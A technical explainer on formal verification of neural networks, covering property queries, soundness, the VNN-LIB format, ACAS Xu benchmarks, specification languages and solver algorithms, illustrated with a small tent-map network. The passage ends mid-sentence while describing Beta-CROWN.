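# Formal verification of neural networks: what properties solvers can express and how their cost grows

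## What a verifier is asked and what it answers

Formal verification of neural networks means proving mathematically that a trained network behaves in a stated way on every input in a stated range. A program called a verifier takes the network, with its weights fixed, and a logical formula about the network's inputs and outputs. It then either proves that the network always behaves as stated or produces an input on which it doesn't.

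Neural network verification grew out of program verification, which tries to prove that software does what it should. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces program verification to a proof Alan Turing wrote in 1949 for a routine that computes factorials, and credits Pulina and Tacchella with first encoding a neural network as logical constraints, in 2010. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) then proved properties of 45 networks built as a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, for instance that the system always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. An annual competition has compared the available tools since 2020. Its latest round set 3,618 problems, each consisting of a network, a formula and a time limit (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural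 Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

Factorial has a mathematical definition, so a proof can show that Turing's routine computes exactly that. Nobody can write down such a definition for "contains a cat", and Albarghouthi concludes that proving a network correct in Turing's sense is unrealistic. People can still write down partial requirements, such as that a slightly brighter photograph should get the same label, or that a robot should not turn right when there is an obstacle on its right. A verified network is therefore one with certain proved properties, and how useful the proof is depends on who chose those properties and how well. Albarghouthi is among those who think that stating the right property is harder than checking it.

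### The network as a function

A feed-forward network is a function f that maps one list of real numbers to another. It is a chain of simpler functions called layers, each applied to the output of the one before. A layer takes a vector z, computes Wz + b, where the weight matrix W and bias vector b are fixed, and then applies an activation function to each coordinate separately. The final layer often has no activation function. Each coordinate of a layer's output is called a neuron.

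The most important activation here is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), defined by ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Its graph has two straight pieces that meet at zero, and a neuron's phase is the piece it is on. A neuron is active when z ≥ 0 and outputs z, and inactive when z ≤ 0 and outputs 0. The phases overlap at z = 0, where both give the same output. Once every neuron's phase is fixed, the network only adds and multiplies by constants. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, with at most one linear piece for each combination of phases.

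A very small network will serve as the example throughout. It has one input x between 0 and 1, two ReLU neurons and one output:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2).

The first neuron receives x, which is never negative on this range, so it is always active and outputs x. The second receives x − 1/2, which runs from −1/2 to 1/2, so it is inactive for the lower half of the inputs and active for the upper half. A neuron whose phase differs between inputs under consideration is called unstable. The network therefore computes f(x) = 2x on the lower half and f(x) = 2x − 4(x − 1/2) = 2 − 2x on the upper half. The graph rises from 0 to 1 at the midpoint and falls back to 0, which is why the function is called the tent map.

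The weights 2 and −4 come from Telgarsky's *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015), which calls the function the "mirror map" and uses it to show that some deep networks have no shallow equivalent of reasonable size. Telgarsky wraps the formula in one more ReLU, which sets the output to 0 when x is outside the range from 0 to 1 and changes nothing inside it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, points out that the outputs also lie between 0 and 1, so the network can take its own output as its next input.

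### From a property to a query

In the formulation of Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a property consists of a set P of inputs and a set Q of acceptable outputs, and it holds if every input in P gives an output in Q:

for all x: if x is in P, then f(x) is in Q.

A verifier does not go through the inputs one at a time to confirm this. It works on the opposite statement, which is the query:

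there exists an x such that x is in P and f(x) is not in Q.

An input that satisfies the query is a counterexample to the property. If one exists, the query is satisfiable and the property is false. If none exists, the query is unsatisfiable and the property is true, because every input obeys it. To prove the property, the verifier must therefore show that no solution can exist, which requires more than searching and finding none.

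Readers need to check how each paper defines its sets. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) use Q for the undesired outputs, so their query looks for an input in P with an output in Q. In the competition, a specification file likewise describes a counterexample. Under either convention, "unsatisfiable" means that no counterexample exists and the property holds.

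Testing cannot establish the same conclusion. The claim that the tent map's output always stays below 0.999 is false only for inputs between 0.4995 and 0.5005, a thousandth of the range, and a thousand tests at random points would all miss that strip about 37 per cent of the time. More tests would find it, but no number of passed tests can prove the true claim that the output never exceeds 1, because there are infinitely many untested points between any two tested ones. In higher dimensions, even a coarse search is infeasible. The competition's networks for the CIFAR-100 image collection take 3,072 numbers as input, and trying only two values for each would require 2^3072 runs.

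### The logic and arithmetic behind the search

The search draws on older constraint solvers. A satisfiability (SAT) solver takes a formula built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and either finds values that make it true or shows that there are none. For example, no values of p and q make the formula "(p or q) and not p and not q" true.

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) replaces the true-or-false variables of Boolean satisfiability with statements from a mathematical theory. For ReLU networks the theory is linear real arithmetic, so a statement is an inequality such as x + 3y ≤ 10, in which variables can be added together and multiplied by constants but not by each other. The usual solvers accept only formulas without explicit quantifiers ("for all" or "there exists"), and they look for one set of values for the unknowns that satisfies the formula.

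Linear programming deals with the case in which "and" is the only connective: a list of linear inequalities that must all hold together, often with a linear quantity to maximise. Algorithms for it run in polynomial time. Mixed-integer linear programming adds the demand that certain variables be whole numbers, and a variable z that may only be 0 or 1 can do the work of an "or". Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, give the standard translation of a ReLU into this form. For the tent map's second neuron, with output b, it reads

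x − 1/2 = b − s, with 0 ≤ b ≤ (1 − z)/2 and 0 ≤ s ≤ z/2.

Setting z = 0 forces the auxiliary variable s to 0 and leaves b = x − 1/2, the active phase. Setting z = 1 forces b to 0 and makes x at most 1/2, the inactive phase. The halves on the right come from the fact that x − 1/2 always lies between −1/2 and 1/2. The translation needs a bound like this for every neuron, and one may not exist when the property leaves an input unbounded.

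In both SMT and mixed-integer programming, the "or" makes a query hard to solve. If the phase of every neuron is fixed, a query made of linear inequalities joined by "and" becomes a linear program, which is easy. If n phases are left open, there can be 2^n linear programs to consider, and Katz and colleagues report that a naive encoding does run into this number. Practical solvers are fast because they avoid checking some of these cases.

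Queries are restricted to linear arithmetic because more expressive arithmetic is much harder to solve. Albarghouthi points out that the best known algorithms for formulas with polynomials take doubly exponential time in the worst case, and that functions such as the cosine make the problem undecidable, meaning that no algorithm settles every instance. A linear query therefore cannot exactly represent an activation with a curved graph, such as the sigmoid. It can instead enclose the curve in a series of boxes. Anything proved about the boxes also holds for the curve, but an apparent counterexample may use a point in a box that is not on the curve.

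### A query settled by hand

The property "the output of the tent map never exceeds 1" has P = the numbers from 0 to 1 and Q = the numbers up to 1. With a and b for the outputs of the two neurons and y for the output of the network, the query asks for values that satisfy all of the following:

- 0 ≤ x ≤ 1
- a = x
- either x ≥ 1/2 and b = x − 1/2, or x ≤ 1/2 and b = 0
- y = 2a − 4b
- y > 1

The second line needs no either-or because the first neuron is active on the whole range, so its inactive case would add no solutions. The one remaining "or" gives two linear problems.

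If the second neuron is active, then x ≥ 1/2 and y = 2 − 2x, so y > 1 would require x < 1/2, a contradiction. If it is inactive, then x ≤ 1/2 and y = 2x, so y > 1 would require x > 1/2, also a contradiction. These two cases cover every input, so the query is unsatisfiable. This short calculation proves that y ≤ 1 for all of the infinitely many allowed inputs.

Changing the last line to y > 3/4 reverses the answer. The active case now requires 1/2 ≤ x < 5/8, which x = 0.6 satisfies. At that input the two neurons output 0.6 and 0.1, so f(0.6) = 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. The property "the output never exceeds 3/4" is therefore false, and x = 0.6 is a counterexample.

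### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if it settles every query, given enough time. The procedure just carried out by hand is both, since it examined every case exactly.

A verifier can easily be sound without being complete. Suppose it computes the range of each neuron separately and ignores that both depend on the same x. The first neuron's output a lies between 0 and 1, and the second's output b lies between 0 and 1/2, so 2a − 4b must lie between −2 and 2. This proves that the network's output never exceeds 2. It doesn't settle whether the output can exceed 1, because the calculation can't rule out a = 1 and b = 0 occurring together, even though no input produces that combination. A sound verifier that uses only these ranges must therefore return "unknown". Many tools accept this weakness in exchange for speed, at least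 as a first attempt.

Definitions of soundness and completeness vary slightly. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound verifier's counterexamples to be genuine, while Liu and colleagues make this a requirement of completeness. The difference matters little because a counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it and looking at the output.

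No such check exists for the answer "unsatisfiable". The evidence is the entire case analysis, and Elboher and colleagues note that a written proof of it can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. They also note that verifiers whose algorithms are sound in theory have turned out to contain bugs. In the competition, a correct answer of either kind earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers generally do not know the true answers in advance. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a counterexample that works. A false claim of proof can therefore escape the penalty if no competitor finds a counterexample. SoundnessBench, a set of problems in the 2026 round, is meant to test the verifiers themselves.

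SobolBox, an entrant in the same round, samples inputs in a well-spread pattern, searches around the most extreme outputs for worse ones, and reports "unsat" if the extremes it has found stay within the allowed limits, according to Ladner and colleagues. Its developer fairly describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound", since even good testing can miss a violation confined to a narrow enough strip of inputs. A sound "unsat" verdict rules out such violations, at least for the network as a function on exact real numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) examines the gap between that function and the floating-point program that a user runs.

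### Where properties get harder

Everything so far has concerned one input, one run of the network and one search. Properties can outgrow this form along three axes.

Properties differ in how many runs of the network they involve. The tent map violates the property "a larger input never gives a smaller output", but showing this takes a pair of inputs, such as 1/2 and 1, whose outputs are 1 and 0. The query therefore has to contain two copies of the network.

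Another is quantifier alternation, where a property switches from "for all" to "there exists". For example, "every number from 0 to 1 is the output for some input" is true of the tent map. Refuting it would require a number y that *every* input fails to produce. The query therefore contains a "for all", and finding one set of values no longer settles it.

Finally, questions differ in how many times the network is applied. The tent map can take its own output as input, so one can ask whether the value stays at or below 1 after ten rounds, or after any number of rounds. Ten rounds are equivalent to a network ten times as deep, but no finite network can represent an unlimited number of rounds.

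The standard language for writing queries has begun to expand in these directions. Its first version could not express a property that involves applying the same network several times. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), which the competition adopted this year, can express properties that involve several networks and several applications of the same network.

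## Properties that fit in one query about one run

Mainstream verifiers accept queries about a single run of a single network. Each query uses "and" and "or" to combine linear inequalities, such as y₁ − y₂ ≥ 0, over the network's inputs and outputs, and one "there exists" covers all the variables.

Within this fragment, "not" adds nothing new, because the negation of a ≤ b is a > b, another linear inequality. A tool that cannot process "or" can run one query per alternative, because an input satisfies "A or B" exactly when it satisfies A or satisfies B. The property holds if all of these queries are unsatisfiable. The competition's format also splits a specification into alternatives, each a list of inequalities that must hold together (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Any combination of "and" and "or"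 can be rewritten in this form, but the result can be much longer. For example, ten two-way "or" conditions joined by "and" become 2^10 = 1,024 alternatives.

### A query file line by line

Verifiers used to have their own input formats. *DNNV* (2021), which presents a tool for translating between them, mentions a benchmark called DAVE whose properties sat inside the code of one verifier, so that no other verifier had used it. Many tools have since adopted a common format, VNN-LIB 1.0. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*, build it from two existing standards. One file holds the network in the Open Neural Network Exchange format (ONNX), which machine-learning frameworks use to pass trained models to each other. A second file holds the constraints, in the syntax of the standard language for SMT solvers.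 For the tent map, that second file could read:

```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(assert (>= X_0 0.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= Y_0 0.75))
```

The first two lines declare two unknown real numbers, the network's input and its output, numbered from zero. Operators come before their operands, so the third line means X_0 ≥ 0. Together with the fourth, it restricts the input to the range from 0 to 1. The last line requires an output of at least 3/4. The solver has to satisfy all the "assert" lines at once. The input 0.6 satisfies them because its output is 0.8, so the query is satisfiable.

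The solver reads the weights 2 and −4 from the ONNX file, not from this one. Here, the letters X and Y mark which unknowns are inputs and which are outputs. The same five lines would work for any network with one input and one output.

The file also doesn't indicate whether it describes wanted or unwanted behaviour. In the competition, it describes a counterexample, but Demarchi and colleagues present the output constraints as a safe zone that the outputs should stay in. *TorchVNNLIB*, a web article about software for loading these files, likewise explains a file ending in Y_0 ≥ Y_1 as a requirement that the first output be at least as large as the second. A competition tool that answered "unsatisfiable" for that file would have proved the opposite, that the first output is always smaller.

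Converting from one reading to the other takes some care, because negating a requirement reverses its inequalities and changes "and" to "or". Demarchi and colleagues give the example of a cruise-control network that receives a car's speed, its speed relative to the car in front and the distance between them, and returns an acceleration y. The requirement is "y ≥ −3 and y ≤ 1", so a counterexample must satisfy "y < −3 or y > 1".

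### Local robustness

The same switch explains the form of the most common query in the field, local robustness. A classifier computes one score per class and assigns the class with the highest score. It is locally robust at an input x̂, with radius ε, if every input that differs from x̂ by at most ε in each coordinate gets the same class as x̂. For a photograph, this means no change of up to ε in each pixel can alter the label.

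Suppose the class at x̂ is number 0 out of three. Robustness requires y₀ > y₁ *and* y₀ > y₂ throughout the box of nearby inputs. A counterexample needs to break only one of these, so the query file ends with

```
(assert (or (>= Y_1 Y_0) (>= Y_2 Y_0)))
```

which means that some other class wins or ties. For CIFAR-100, with its hundred classes, the line has 99 alternatives.

Robustness compares the classes the network assigns to two inputs, but it fits in a query about one run because one of those inputs, x̂, is known. Running the network once on x̂ gives its class, which the query includes as a constant. If x̂ could also vary, the query would need a second copy of the network.

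The tent map becomes a classifier if an output of at least 1/2 counts as "high" and anything lower as "low". Inputs from 1/4 to 3/4 are then classified as high. The nearest edge of that range is 0.15 away from x̂ = 0.6, so the network is robust there with radius 0.1. It is not robust with radius 0.2, because x = 0.8 has an output of 0.4 and is therefore a counterexample.

A robustness property can also limit how far the output scores move, without referring to classes. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write this property as one line of mathematics: if x is within ε of x̂, then f(x) is within δ of f(x̂). For a network with 792 inputs and 10 classes, the corresponding VNN-LIB file has a couple of thousand lines, because every input needs its own lower and upper bound.

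Other robustness properties hold if any one of several conditions is met. The competition's object-detection benchmark uses a reduced version of YOLO, a network that divides an image into 13 × 13 cells and proposes five boxes in each. The property holds if at least one of the 845 boxes still identifies the object with enough confidence after a small change to the image. A counterexample must therefore make all 845 boxes fail at once.

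### Aircraft advisories

The oldest benchmark still in use comes from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Its designers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time left until the aircraft lose safe vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. The five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the *lowest* score determines the advice.

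Engineers who worked on the system formulated ten properties. In the competition, the first four apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 queries. They use "and" and "or" in different ways:

| Property | Requirement | What a counterexample must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1500 | That score exceeds 1500 |
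| 3 | If the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the advice is not "clear of conflict" | The score for "clear of conflict" is no higher than the second score *and* the third *and* the fourth *and* the fifth |
| 5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | At least one of the other four scores is no higher than the score for "strong right" |
| 7 | If the height separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | "Strong left" has the lowest score, *or* "strong right" has |

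Property 6, which requires "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away, also has an "or" in its input constraints, because the intruder may be to the left or the right but not within 0.7 radians of straight ahead.

The sentences in the table are broader than the formulas. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* lists the exact bounds. For property 3, "directly ahead" means within 0.06 radians, about 3.4 degrees. Both aircraft must be flying at 960 feet per second or more, and they must be 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart, so a proof of property 3 does not apply to an intruder 2,000 feet ahead.

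MathWorks proved this property for 42 networks and found counterexamples for three. These three, which the original experiments had left out, are the networks for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict" and at least 60 seconds until the height separation is lost. With that much time left, "clear of conflict" may be good advice. The written requirement leaves out height, so the flaw may be in the requirement rather than in the networks.

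### Moving the property into the network

Some properties concern a quantity that is neither an input nor an output. The main workaround is to add layers that compute the quantity as an output, so that a query can bound it like any other output.

Suppose we want to prove that the tent map's output y is at least as large as its input x whenever x ≤ 2/3. Linear arithmetic can express y ≥ x, but the standard form of a property cannot, because it constrains inputs and outputs separately. A skip connection solves the problem by carrying x to the end of the network, where an extra layer computes d = f(x) − x. The solver then searches for an input from 0 to 2/3 with d < 0. If the second neuron is inactive, d = 2x − x = x, which is never negative in this range. If it is active, d = 2 − 3x, which is negative only when x > 2/3. The query is therefore unsatisfiable, which proves the claim.

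The LinearizeNN benchmark does the same with a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Its proposers had approximated the network with linear formulas, one for each region of inputs, and wanted to prove that the network's output stays within a fixed margin of the formula's value, so the allowed range depends on the input. They said a limitation of VNN-LIB forced them to add a skip connection, followed by a linear layer that evaluates the formula.

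Extra layers can also adapt a property to a verifier that handles only one kind. The MathWorks function checks only whether the same class wins throughout a box. For property 1, the company multiplied all scores by −1, so that the highest one wins, and attached a layer with two outputs. One output is always 0 and the other is the "clear of conflict" score plus 1500. The property holds if the second output always wins. Property 3 needs the highest of the four other scores, which ReLUs can compute because

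max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a).

The maximum of four numbers takes three such ReLUs, each with two phases that the verifier may have to check separately. The direct query for property 3 has only four inequalities joined by "and", which add no extra cases.

In the ml4acopf benchmark, a plain ReLU network predicts how to run an electricity grid, and the property concerns how badly those predictions can violate the grid's physical constraints. For instance, the power flowing into each junction must equal the power flowing out. These constraints contain sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB cannot express, so the proposers built a second component that computes the violations and joined it to the first. The property can then be expressed, but the verifier has to enclose the curves of the sines and cosines inside the network, which loses as much exactness as enclosing them in a formula would.

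One part of the NN4Sys benchmark is based on a system that uses a tree of networks to find records in a database. The first network's prediction determines which second network to run, and verification tools handle such switches badly or not at all. The benchmark instead uses a single larger network trained to replace the tree.

LinearizeNN and ml4acopf keep the original network intact inside a larger one, so a proof carries over to the original if the added layers are correct. Someone has to check those layers, because a wrong sign in one would give a valid proof of the wrong property. In NN4Sys, the proof covers a network that learned the same task as the tree, so it gives no guarantee for the tree itself, which may give a different output on any input.

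In every case, the verifier reads a different file from the one that runs in the product. *VNN-LIB 2.0* lists this as a fault of merging networks before verification, and its richer declarations remove the need for some of that merging. But it keeps the arithmetic operations of version 1.0, so the sines and cosines of the power grid still have to go into the network.

### Concepts without a formula

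"Directly ahead" can be written as a formula because the ACAS Xu inputs are physical measurements. An image classifier's inputs are pixel values, and nobody has a formula over pixels that is true of every picture of a stop sign and false of everything else. Such a formula would be a perfect stop-sign detector, so there would be little reason to train a network.

The verifier therefore works on a substitute region. If this region leaves out some real stop signs, the network may fail on them even though the verifier has proved the property. If it includes inputs that are not stop signs, the verifier may report counterexamples that do not matter. Cordeiro and colleagues give a small example of the second problem. Suppose an input means "yes" at 0 and "no" at 1. The exact constraint is "x = 0 or x = 1", but each such "or" adds computation, so the usual constraint is 0 ≤ x ≤ 1. A proof for the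 whole interval covers both real values, but a counterexample at 0.97 is meaningless.

For images, the usual substitute is a collection of small boxes around sample pictures, each with its own local robustness query. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the ideal region as the data manifold, the inputs a network will receive in use, and the boxes around training images as an approximation to it. The competition's traffic-sign benchmark shows how rough this approximation can be. It uses three German road-sign photographs for each of three networks and five radii for each photograph, which makes 45 queries. Proving all 45 would cover at most nine photographs and their immediate neighbours. The largest radius is 15, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255. If the camera moves slightly to one side, pixels at the edge of the sign change from red to background, often by far more than 15. This puts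 the new picture outside the box, though a person would hardly notice the difference.

Another substitute puts an image generator in front of the network and describes the region by the generator's inputs. In the cGAN benchmark, the generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and it draws a road scene with a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The query restricts all five generator inputs to small ranges, and the solver searches for an estimate outside a slightly wider range. Five inputs replace the thousands of values in an image, and because one of them is the distance, a query can specify a vehicle at roughly a given distance.

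The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it doesn't apply to fog if the generator never produces fog. A counterexample is ambiguous, because the generator may have rendered the vehicle at the wrong distance or the second network may have misjudged it. The two networks might also share an error, since they were trained together, and then a proof would show only that their outputs are consistent with each other. The dist-shift benchmark is narrower. Its generator applies a learned version of shearing, a sideways slant, to one given image of a handwritten digit, and the classifier must classify every result correctly. This covers slants too large for a pixel box, but only for that digit image and only as the generator learned to produce them.

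For text, the safeNLP benchmark draws its boxes in an embedding space, where a language model represents each sentence as a list of 30 numbers. One of its two networks has to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. For each such question, the benchmark's proposers generated variants with the same meaning by altering characters and words and by having a language model rephrase it. They then computed the smallest box containing all the variants' embeddings. The solver searches this box for a point that the network classifies wrongly.

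The box is not guaranteed to match the meaning of the question. A new paraphrase can fall outside it. Most points inside it may not correspond to any sentence, and some could belong to sentences that mean something else. The proof also covers only the small classifier that takes the embeddings as input, which has 128 hidden neurons, and not the model that computes them.

### Specifications that people can read

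Cordeiro and colleagues argue that many of these difficulties are problems of language design. They say VNN-LIB 1.0 expresses too little, needs thousands of lines for properties that can be written mathematically in one, lacks a formal definition and cannot refer to a dataset. ONNX, the format for the networks, has a similar problem, since its official description of a convolution, a basic operation in image networks, amounts to one sentence without a formula. They propose a higher-level language that software translates into solver queries.

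Vehicle is such a language. In its notation, the requirement that the tent map's output stay below 3/4 looks roughly like this:

```
@network
f : Tensor Real [1] -> Tensor Real [1]

@property
below : Bool
below = forall x . 0 <= x <= 1 => f [ x ] ! 0 < 0.75
```

The first part of the specification declares a network with one input and one output. The last line reads "for all x, if x is between 0 and 1, then output number 0 of f at x is below 0.75". The user states what should be true, and the software produces the negated query.

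One readable property often becomes many queries, according to Vehicle's *Verifying a specification*. This typically happens when an "and" follows a "for all", because each of the joined conditions can fail separately. Robustness with ten classes can require nine queries per image, or 4,500 for a dataset of 500 images. Vehicle stores the queries with a plan for combining the answers into a verdict on the original property. It also stores a hash of the network file, so a later check fails if the file has changed since the proof. Vehicle can write queries in VNN-LIB format, but the only verifier it runs itself is Marabou. Vehicle rejects products of variables, such as x · x, and certain mixtures of "for all" and "there exists", because the underlying solvers cannot handle them.

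Vehicle also addresses what Cordeiro and colleagues call the embedding gap, the difference between the quantities people reason about and the numbers a network receives. For example, the competition's versions of the ACAS Xu networks need shifted and rescaled inputs and outputs, according to MathWorks' *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, so the 1,500 feet of property 3 do not appear as 1500 in the query. A Vehicle specification can include the conversion and state the requirement in feet. The argument for a complete system then has three steps. Solvers handle the first, that the network satisfies the query's property. Vehicle's translation handles the second, that the network together with its conversions satisfies the requirement in feet. The third is that the program around the network is therefore safe, and for this Vehicle can pass the result to Agda, a program in which people write proofs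 that a computer checks.

Better specification languages would fix much of what Cordeiro and colleagues criticise, although several of these critics have a stake in the matter because they develop Vehicle, Marabou or CAISAR, a platform similar to Vehicle that works with more verifiers. Better languages would not solve the stop sign problem. A Vehicle specification can name the dataset and the size of the boxes, so a reader can see what the proof covers, but the region is still a collection of boxes around photographs.

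The closest thing to a reply is *VNN-LIB 2.0*, which Daggitt also co-wrote. It formally defines the query language but leaves datasets and "for all" to higher-level tools. It also defends keeping the network in a separate file, arguing that verifiers can then work directly on the deployed file. Cordeiro and colleagues would ideally have a single language instead, for training networks, stating their properties and proving them. They concede that existing tools have too large a head start for this to happen soon, and consider precisely defined interfaces between separate tools more realistic.

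## How the solvers decide a query

The solvers differ mainly in how they avoid trying all 2^n combinations of phases that n unstable neurons can have.

### Simplex search with late splits

The simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs, keeps a trial value for every variable. These values satisfy the equations at every step, but some may lie outside their bounds. The algorithm picks a variable that is out of bounds, moves it back inside, and adjusts others so that the equations still hold. It has found a solution when every variable is within its bounds. If a variable is out of bounds and every variable that could be adjusted to bring it back is already at its limit, no solution exists.

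Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built for the ACAS Xu networks, extends this method to ReLUs. It gives each neuron two variables, z for the ReLU's input and b for its output, and also lets b differ temporarily from max(0, z). It first repairs variables that are out of bounds, then neurons where b still differs from max(0, z).

Take the tent map and the query y ≥ 1.1. Only the second neuron matters, so z = x − 1/2 and y = 2x − 4b. Starting from x = 0 and b = 0, one possible run begins like this:

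| Step | x | z | b | y | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise x until y is 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0 | 1.1 | b should be 0.05 |
| Correct b | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 | y is too small |
| Raise x | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.1 | b should be 0.15 |
| Correct b | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.7 | y is too small |
| Raise x | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 1.1 | b should be 0.35 |

Each repair of b pulls y below 1.1, and each repair of y violates the neuron's ReLU constraint again. Reluplex splits a neuron into two cases after repairing it five times, a threshold Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. Both cases then fail, as they did for y > 1 in the hand calculation, so the query is unsatisfiable.

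For the query y ≥ 3/4, Reluplex finds a counterexample in a single step, without splitting. Raising x to 0.375 makes y equal to 0.75 and z equal to −0.125, and b is already 0, the correct value for that z.

Reluplex also tightens the bounds on its variables as it searches. If the new bounds rule out a negative input to a neuron, that neuron is active and needs no split. On the ACAS Xu networks, Reluplex often had to split only about 10 per cent of the 300 neurons. Property 3 took about 1,240 splits and 11 minutes per network on average. Property 1, which covers a larger input region, took about 37,000 splits and 2.7 hours for each of the 41 networks that Reluplex finished, and it timed out on the other four.

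Katz and colleagues also ran general-purpose solvers on eight simple satisfiable queries, with a limit of four hours each. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds. They tested four SMT solvers, of which two solved no queries and the others solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and mixed-integer programs, solved three in about a second each and timed out on the rest. Its logs showed that it failed whenever it had to split a query into cases.

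Marabou is the successor to Reluplex. By default, version 2.0 adds up how far all the neurons are from satisfying their ReLU constraints and tries to reduce this total to zero, instead of repairing neurons one by one. If the total reaches zero, it has found a counterexample. When it stops making progress, it splits on the neuron with the largest estimated effect on the total. It also recomputes bounds for the whole network in every new case, using the methods described below.

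### One binary variable per neuron

Instead of building a special solver, one can translate the network into a mixed-integer program and use an existing one. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between L and U, with L below 0 and U above 0. The most common translation is the big-M encoding, which uses a variable δ that must be 0 or 1 and four inequalities:

b ≥ 0, b ≥ z, b ≤ U·δ, b ≤ z − L·(1 − δ).

This is the general form of Sälzer and Lange's translation, shown earlier for the tent map, but with the meanings of 0 and 1 swapped. Here δ = 1 forces the active phase and δ = 0 forces the inactive one. In each phase, one of the two upper limits on b is too loose to have any effect. The "M" stands for the large constant that makes it loose, which is U or −L here. Stable neurons don't need a δ.

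A mixed-integer solver begins by letting every δ take any value from 0 to 1, which leaves a linear program. If the bound from this program does not settle the query, the solver picks a δ and sets it to 0 in one copy of the problem and to 1 in another. It then computes a bound for each copy and splits further only where the bound is not good enough. This method is called branch and bound.

Letting δ vary freely is a relaxation, which replaces the network's possible behaviours with a larger, simpler set that contains them all. Anything proved for the larger set also holds for the network. Here, the relaxation allows every pair (z, b) in a triangle. The two lower sides are the ReLU's graph, b = 0 and b = z, and the upper side is the chord joining the graph's endpoints at z = L and z = U. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) notes that the convex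 relaxations common in verification are equivalent to this one.

The size of the triangle depends on L and U. For the tent map, the exact limits −1/2 and 1/2 give the chord b ≤ x/2, so y ≥ 2x − 2x = 0, which is the true minimum. With the looser but still valid limits −10 and 10, the chord rises to b ≤ x/2 + 4.75, and the relaxation proves only y ≥ −19. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) therefore treats tight limits as critical. It first computes intervals for all neurons with a fast method, then uses slower, more precise methods only where they could still improve the encoding.

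The tent map is an easy case. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) notes that the big-M relaxation of a neuron is as tight as possible if the layer before it has only one value. With more inputs, the relaxation is often loose, which makes the solver converge slowly. Big-M is nevertheless the most widely used encoding, according to *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025), although branching algorithms tailored to the constraints outperform standard mixed-integer models.

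### Bounds from straight lines

Bound propagation computes lower and upper bounds layer by layer, without a linear programming solver. The simplest version computes an interval for each neuron, which gave the loose range from −2 to 2 for the tent map earlier. Linear bound propagation tracks how each neuron depends on x by bounding it with straight lines instead of constants.

To find an upper bound on y = 2x − 4b, we need a lower bound on b, since b has a negative weight. ReLU(z) is at least 0 and at least z, so it is also at least αz for any α between 0 and 1. Replacing b by α(x − 1/2) gives

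y ≤ 2x − 4α(x − 1/2) = (2 − 4α)x + 2α.

The right-hand side is a straight line in x, so its maximum on the range from 0 to 1 is at one of the ends: 2α at x = 0 or 2 − 2α at x = 1. With α = 0 or α = 1, the larger value is 2, no better than plain intervals. With α = 1/2, both values are 1, which proves the property "the output never exceeds 1" without any split. The chord b ≤ x/2 gives the lower bound y ≥ 0, so the two bounds match the true range, from 0 to 1, exactly.

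A program can find a good α by gradient descent, the method used to train networks. From α = 0, each increase of 0.1 lowers the upper bound by 0.2, so the program keeps increasing α until α reaches 1/2. It can stop earlier, because every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound.

In a deeper network, the program writes the output in terms of the last hidden layer, replaces each unstable neuron there with one of its lines, and continues backwards until only the inputs remain. The sign of a neuron's weight determines whether the program uses the upper or the lower line. The lines depend on L and U, so the program must first bound every hidden neuron in the same way. CROWN is the standard version of this method, and α-CROWN also optimises the slopes. Both consist mostly of matrix multiplications, so they run fast on graphics processors (GPUs), which ordinary linear programming solvers do not exploit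 well.

### Splitting neurons and splitting inputs

If the bounds do not settle a query, the verifier α,β-CROWN uses branch and bound. For example, it can split the tent map's unstable neuron into an active and an inactive case. In the active case, b = x − 1/2 and y = 2 − 2x. Over the whole range from 0 to 1, this formula reaches 2 at x = 0, where the neuron is inactive, so the bound has to take the condition x ≥ 1/2 into account.

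A linear program can include the condition as one more inequality. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, found a way to do without the linear program. They add the term β(x − 1/2) to the bound, where β is any number that is at least 0. This term is never negative when the neuron is active, so

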